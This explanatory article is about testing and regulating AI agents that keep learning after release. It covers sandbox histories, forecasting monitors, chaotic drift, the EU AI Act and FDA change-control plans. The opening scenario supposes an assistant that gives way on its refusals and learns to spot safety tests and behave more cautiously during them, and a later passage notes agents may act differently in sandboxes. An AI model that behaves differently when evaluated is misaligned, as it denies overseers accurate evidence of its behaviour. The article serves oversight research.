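Barez imagines a coding assistant called CodeBot that updates its weights whenever users accept or correct its suggestions. Before release, it refuses to write malware and knows little about exploiting security flaws. Security researchers then discuss such flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting them. Other users object to its refusals, often with good reason, and it learns to give way. It may also learn to recognise safety tests by their formal, systematic style and behave more cautiously during them than in ordinary use. These scenarios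 are hypothetical, but experiments have shown that learning from harmless work can weaken refusals.

If each customer's copy of CodeBot learns separately, there is no longer a single system to test. A copy at a security firm and a copy at a school would share a test report, but after six months they could differ a lot in what they know and which requests they refuse.

Learning after release can also undo safeguards that rely on keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model. A developer may remove material such as detailed work on dangerous pathogens from the training data, but a model that keeps learning can pick it up later from documents its users upload. Tests run at release can't detect what the model learns afterwards.

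Testing the agent constantly creates a problem, because an agent that learns from everything also learns from its tests. An evaluator can avoid this by testing a copy and then discarding it. The number of tests is a harder problem. A company that ships a new checkpoint every five hours could test each one, about five a day. But if 1.2 billion people each had an assistant with its own memory, testing every assistant once with 800 safety prompts would require 960 billion answers.

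### Giving a system a history before release

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes as well as how it behaves on release day. They describe a system by its capabilities (what it can do) and its propensities (what it tends to do, such as refuse or flatter), which together make up its behavioural profile. As the system learns, its profile changes along a path they call a trajectory. An evaluator would study many trajectories before release and then try to forecast the trajectory of each agent in use.

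The profile leaves out individual facts, such as a password the agent has memorised, and the agent's tools and permissions. Both can matter a great deal. An assistant becomes more dangerous if somebody connects it to a bank account, even if its profile hasn't changed.

The first part of the proposal is a sandbox, a controlled environment in which copies of the system live through long simulated histories:

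1. The evaluator starts many copies of the released version and gives each a different series of sessions.
2. The inputs come from fixed scripts, from simulated users who react to what the system writes, or from the system's own choices about what to do next. Some scripts imitate attackers.
3. After each task, the system gets feedback from a rule, a simulated person or its own reflection, and learns from it as it would in real use.
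4. At regular intervals, the evaluator switches learning off, measures the system's capabilities and propensities, and switches learning on again.

Step 2 matters because a fixed script can't reproduce feedback loops, such as generous refunds attracting more people who ask for refunds. Simulated customers could reproduce them, if they are realistic enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a system may also behave differently if it detects that it is in a sandbox.

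The tests in step 4 have to be broad, because learning can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the task. In one reported case, rewarding a model for a "nerdy" personality made it talk about goblins more often. But with 200 histories, ten tests in each and 800 prompts per test, the evaluator needs 1.6 million answers for a single safety measure, in addition to the histories themselves.

The second part is a monitor, a model that learns from the sandbox records to predict behaviour. Each training example contains the system's state, the inputs it received next and its measured profile afterwards. After release, the monitor might use an assistant's memory and upcoming work to forecast a 4% chance that within a month the assistant will comply with more than 2% of harmful requests. The forecasts should be calibrated, so that about 4% of the assistants with that forecast reach that level.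 The monitor should also warn when an agent becomes hard to predict or when its recent inputs look like deliberate steering.

Forecasting months ahead is much harder than forecasting the effect of the next session, because the monitor has to predict what users will ask, which depends partly on what the agent tells them in the meantime.

Very few tools exist for predicting how an agent will change as it learns. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a working monitor by Bigelow and colleagues, which uses a Bayesian model to predict how a language model's behaviour shifts as evidence accumulates in its context. It covers only learning within a session. The benchmarks for learning in stored memory are narrow. Some experiments on safety drift, such as those by Shao and colleagues, resemble small sandboxes, but they didn't produce a tool that forecasts what another agent will do.

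### Small differences and several end states

Even a well-built sandbox could mislead an evaluator. Pacchiardi and colleagues draw two possible obstacles from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how things change when each state depends on the one before.

One is chaos, the reason weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference between two starting states grows exponentially:

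δ<sub>n</sub> = δ<sub>0</sub> e<sup>λn</sup>

Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the initial difference, δ<sub>n</sub> is the difference after n updates, and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is positive. If the difference between two copies of an agent doubles with every update, a difference of one millionth grows to about one after 20 updates. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only ten updates. If agents behave like this, a monitor trained on sandbox histories will soon fail on real histories, because they always differ slightly from the sandbox ones.

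The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, states that it settles into and tends not to leave. Suppose a customer-service agent remembers last month's refund requests. For each new request it retrieves three of those cases at random and does what it did in most of them. If it granted a share r of requests last month, the share this month is the probability that at least two of the three retrieved cases were refunds:

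next r = 3r² − 2r³

An agent that starts at 40% falls to 35%, 28%, 20% and then 10%, and ends up refusing everybody, while one that starts at 60% rises to 65%, 72%, 80% and then 90%, and ends up paying everybody. If every copy in the sandbox starts between 30% and 45%, and none happens to rise above 50%, the evaluator sees only agents that become stricter. After release, one unusual month, perhaps because of a faulty product, could push an agent to 60%, and it would then keep getting more generous even after the fault was fixed.

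More sandbox runs reduce these risks but can't rule them out. If 1% of histories led to a bad end state, 300 independent runs would all miss it about 5% of the time, so 300 clean runs are good evidence that the rate is below roughly 1%. But if a million assistants each learn separately, a 1% rate would leave about 10,000 of them in a bad end state. The estimate also holds only if the simulated histories resemble real ones, and an attacker will look for histories that nobody simulated.

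Chaos is also easier to demonstrate than to rule out. Two nearly identical copies of a system whose behavior diverges widely are enough to demonstrate it, while proving its absence would require a guarantee about every state the system could reach. Randomness alone doesn't determine whether an agent will stay in its current state. A random event can push the agent out of a weakly stable state, but users who reward its current habits can make that state harder to leave.

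Pacchiardi and colleagues argue by analogy with simpler systems that both problems are plausible for language models, but they don't demonstrate either in a working agent. Long-run averages can also be predictable when individual paths are not, as with climate and weather. A developer might therefore be able to estimate how many assistants will go wrong without knowing which ones.

### Making agents easier to test

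Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend that evaluators start with the memory features already in use and measure how serious the two obstacles are, so that developers can use the results to choose how their agents learn. They suggest four directions.

One safeguard is a contractive update rule, which brings two copies of an agent closer together whenever both receive the same input. A running average does this, since each new outcome shrinks the gap between two estimates by the same fraction. Such a rule prevents chaos, but the copies lose their old differences only by forgetting what caused them. Copies with different users can still diverge, since they receive different inputs.

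The second direction is about what the agent seeks out. A curious agent explores, so it is less likely to get stuck in one state but is harder to predict. An agent that avoids surprises is steadier but may settle into a habit that is hard to change.

The remaining two are simpler. A developer can stop an agent from accumulating experience beyond the period over which forecasts are reliable. It can also install a circuit breaker, which pauses learning or rolls it back when a monitor can no longer predict the agent's behavior, though this requires a monitor that works. Both seem the most practical for current products, since a company can limit the age of a memory or restore an old copy of it without inventing a new learning algorithm.

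One objection is that no general-purpose learner can avoid chaos and multiple end states. Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that nobody can know without trying to build one and measuring the result. This reply is reasonable, but it means the proposal could fail. Another objection is that developers can't fully test today's agents either, because customers combine models with tools in ways nobody foresaw. The reply is that testing many possible histories would help with this problem too.

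Output filters may not be enough, because developers tune many monitors on the released version of an agent. These monitors may raise false alarms about tasks the agent has since learned to do properly, or miss new kinds of mistakes. A filter for abusive language, however, should keep working, since what counts as abuse doesn't depend on what the agent has learned. Developers already fine-tune models before release to find out what they could become, but Pacchiardi and colleagues say these tests don't use information about the particular experience an agent is having. Researchers in older work on online learning could run a complete test after every step because the tasks were few and well defined. A general-purpose assistant that learns separately for each user has too many tasks and versions for that.

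Barez hopes to check an agent's internal mechanisms instead of its answers. If researchers knew which, say, 50 features inside a network produce refusals, they could check those features after every update and perhaps find a problem before behaviour visibly changed. But methods for following such features through training aren't yet mature, and a model might also keep all of the features and learn a new way around them.

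### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has two provisions written for systems that keep learning. Both apply only to systems the law classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or acts as a safety component in a medical device, so they do not cover an ordinary coding agent or chatbot.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a hiring system that learns from its own shortlists wrongly rejects applicants from one college, it never sees how they would have performed, so it can't discover its mistake. Interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants would give it the missing data.

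The second provision requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, which establishes that it meets the law's requirements, and to pass another after a "substantial modification". The European Commission's *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes to such a system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

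To use this exception, the provider must know in advance how learning will change the system's performance, which is close to the forecasting problem that Pacchiardi and colleagues describe. A provider can manage this for a narrow model that retrains on fresh data of the same kind. But a language-model agent can learn almost anything from its users, so a provider could hardly write a description of the changes that was both complete and specific.

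For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it also decides how broad the list of expected changes should be. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose a broad description at the start to reduce the number of reassessments later.

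CERRE also gives examples of changes that could be either routine maintenance or a substantial modification, depending on whether they were foreseen in the first assessment. A retailer might retrain its hiring system on the latest twelve months of applications, and the system's accuracy might shift slightly between demographic groups. Or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer, much more accurate one. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

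The Act is hard to apply to general-purpose agents, partly because they have no first assessment to compare against. CERRE also notes that an agent connected to a company's systems might start doing high-risk work, such as sorting job applicants, although nobody deployed it for that purpose. The Act mostly assigns responsibility to whoever changes a system's intended purpose, but in this case no person has changed it.

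#### Dates and amendments

Developers don't have to meet these requirements yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July 2026, didn't change the wording on learning systems but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation doesn't postpone Article 43 itself, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply.

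The transition rules leave a gap for learning systems. If a provider sells a high-risk system before the relevant date, the Act covers it only once its design changes significantly, although systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The Act doesn't specify whether months of learning can amount to such a change. A provider could argue that the learning method is the design and that it has stayed the same.

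The same regulation lists the technologies that certifying bodies can apply to assess. One entry covers systems that learn from their environment, but it belongs to a group that excludes generative AI. Agents come under a separate entry for emerging technologies, and that entry doesn't mention learning. A body could therefore be formally qualified to certify agents without any particular expertise in how they change.

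The rules for medical devices may change again. The UK Government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* describes a Commission proposal of 16 December 2025 to simplify the EU's device laws. According to text quoted by CPME (2026), an association of European doctors, the proposal would move medical devices to a part of the AI Act where sector law sets most of the requirements. The July 2026 regulation moved machinery to that part but did not move medical devices.

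### Approved change plans for medical devices

The United States has a similar arrangement for medical devices. A December 2022 law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The plan can include updates that software installs automatically, but the device's intended use must stay the same.

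CERRE describes a hospital device that estimates a patient's risk of death or major complications within 30 days of an operation. To illustrate such a plan with invented numbers, suppose the manufacturer may retrain the device every six months on the same kinds of data from new patients. It may release an update only if the updated device identifies at least 90% of the patients who later had a major complication, after allowing for chance.

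If the new version identifies 372 of 400 such patients, its rate is 93% and the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval is about 90.9%, so the update passes. If it identifies 93 of 100, the rate is the same but the lower end is about 88.8%, so the manufacturer needs more data. An update that added smartwatch readings would fall outside the plan, which allows only the old kinds of data. In the US, the manufacturer would probably need a new review, and in the EU the change would probably count as a substantial modification.

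The plan becomes much harder to follow if the device learns separately in each hospital, because each copy then needs its own test. With a complication rate of 4%, finding 400 patients with complications requires following 10,000 operations. A hospital that performs 5,000 a year would need two years of data to approve one update.

Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that the update is safe for the hospital as a whole. In CERRE's example, another company's system monitors patients after surgery and raises an alarm if they get worse. It uses the first device's risk class to set its alarm threshold, so alarms go off earlier for high-risk patients. Suppose "high risk" means 10% or more. The first device's old version gave a typical 80-year-old a risk of 12%, and the update corrects this to 8%. The new estimate is more accurate, but it moves the patient into the low-risk class, so the second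 system doesn't alert a nurse until the patient's readings are worse. Its manufacturer tested it when the low-risk class contained few people of that age.

Under EU law, neither system necessarily counts as substantially modified, because the plan covers the update to the first system and nobody has changed the second. The hospital or the manufacturers would have to test the whole chain to find the problem. The same problem can arise when several AI agents pass work to one another and only one of them learns.

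### When developers test again

Whether developers repeat a dangerous-capability test on a general-purpose model depends largely on their own safety frameworks. The versions that three large companies published in 2025 use different triggers for retesting.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full new assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered major changes in how the company deployed a model, such as significant new features that made an earlier safety report inapplicable. It also covered small updates that brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for a further assessment if a later version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or performed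 materially better. Companies revise these documents often, so the exact triggers may have changed by late 2026.

Learning after release would probably count under all three in some circumstances. Anthropic's six-month rule fits gradual change best, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a sudden change. But a model updated every five hours would go through almost 900 versions between assessments. It is also unclear whether notes in an agent's memory would count as one of the improvements.

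Under OpenAI's wording, switching on continual learning would plausibly count as a significant new feature and so require a new assessment. What the agent learned afterwards would require another assessment only if it led to an unexpected gain or made the earlier report inapplicable. Google DeepMind's trigger has a similar weakness, because the company can detect that a model has become materially more capable only if it already runs smaller tests regularly.

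These triggers also respond mainly to rising capability, but some of the drift in experiments was a loss of caution, as with Shao and colleagues' bug-fixing agent. A company that waited for a large gain in capability could miss a loss of caution, although OpenAI's clause about outdated safety reports might cover it.

Barez suggests rules written specifically for systems that change. They could require a developer to keep an agent within a measured distance of the version it tested, and exceeding that distance would automatically trigger a new evaluation. They could also require the developer to log what the agent learned, so that investigators can trace a harmful action to the original training or to later experience. More ambitiously, developers could separate the parts of a model that hold its safety behaviour from those that learn, and regulators could monitor the model's behaviour continuously.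 Barez considers none of these ideas fully developed. The log is the easiest to start with, because a company that stores memories as text already has most of it. A distance limit is harder, because it would have to be based on test results, such as the refusal rate on a fixed set of requests, and a regulator would have to keep those requests out of the agent's experience.
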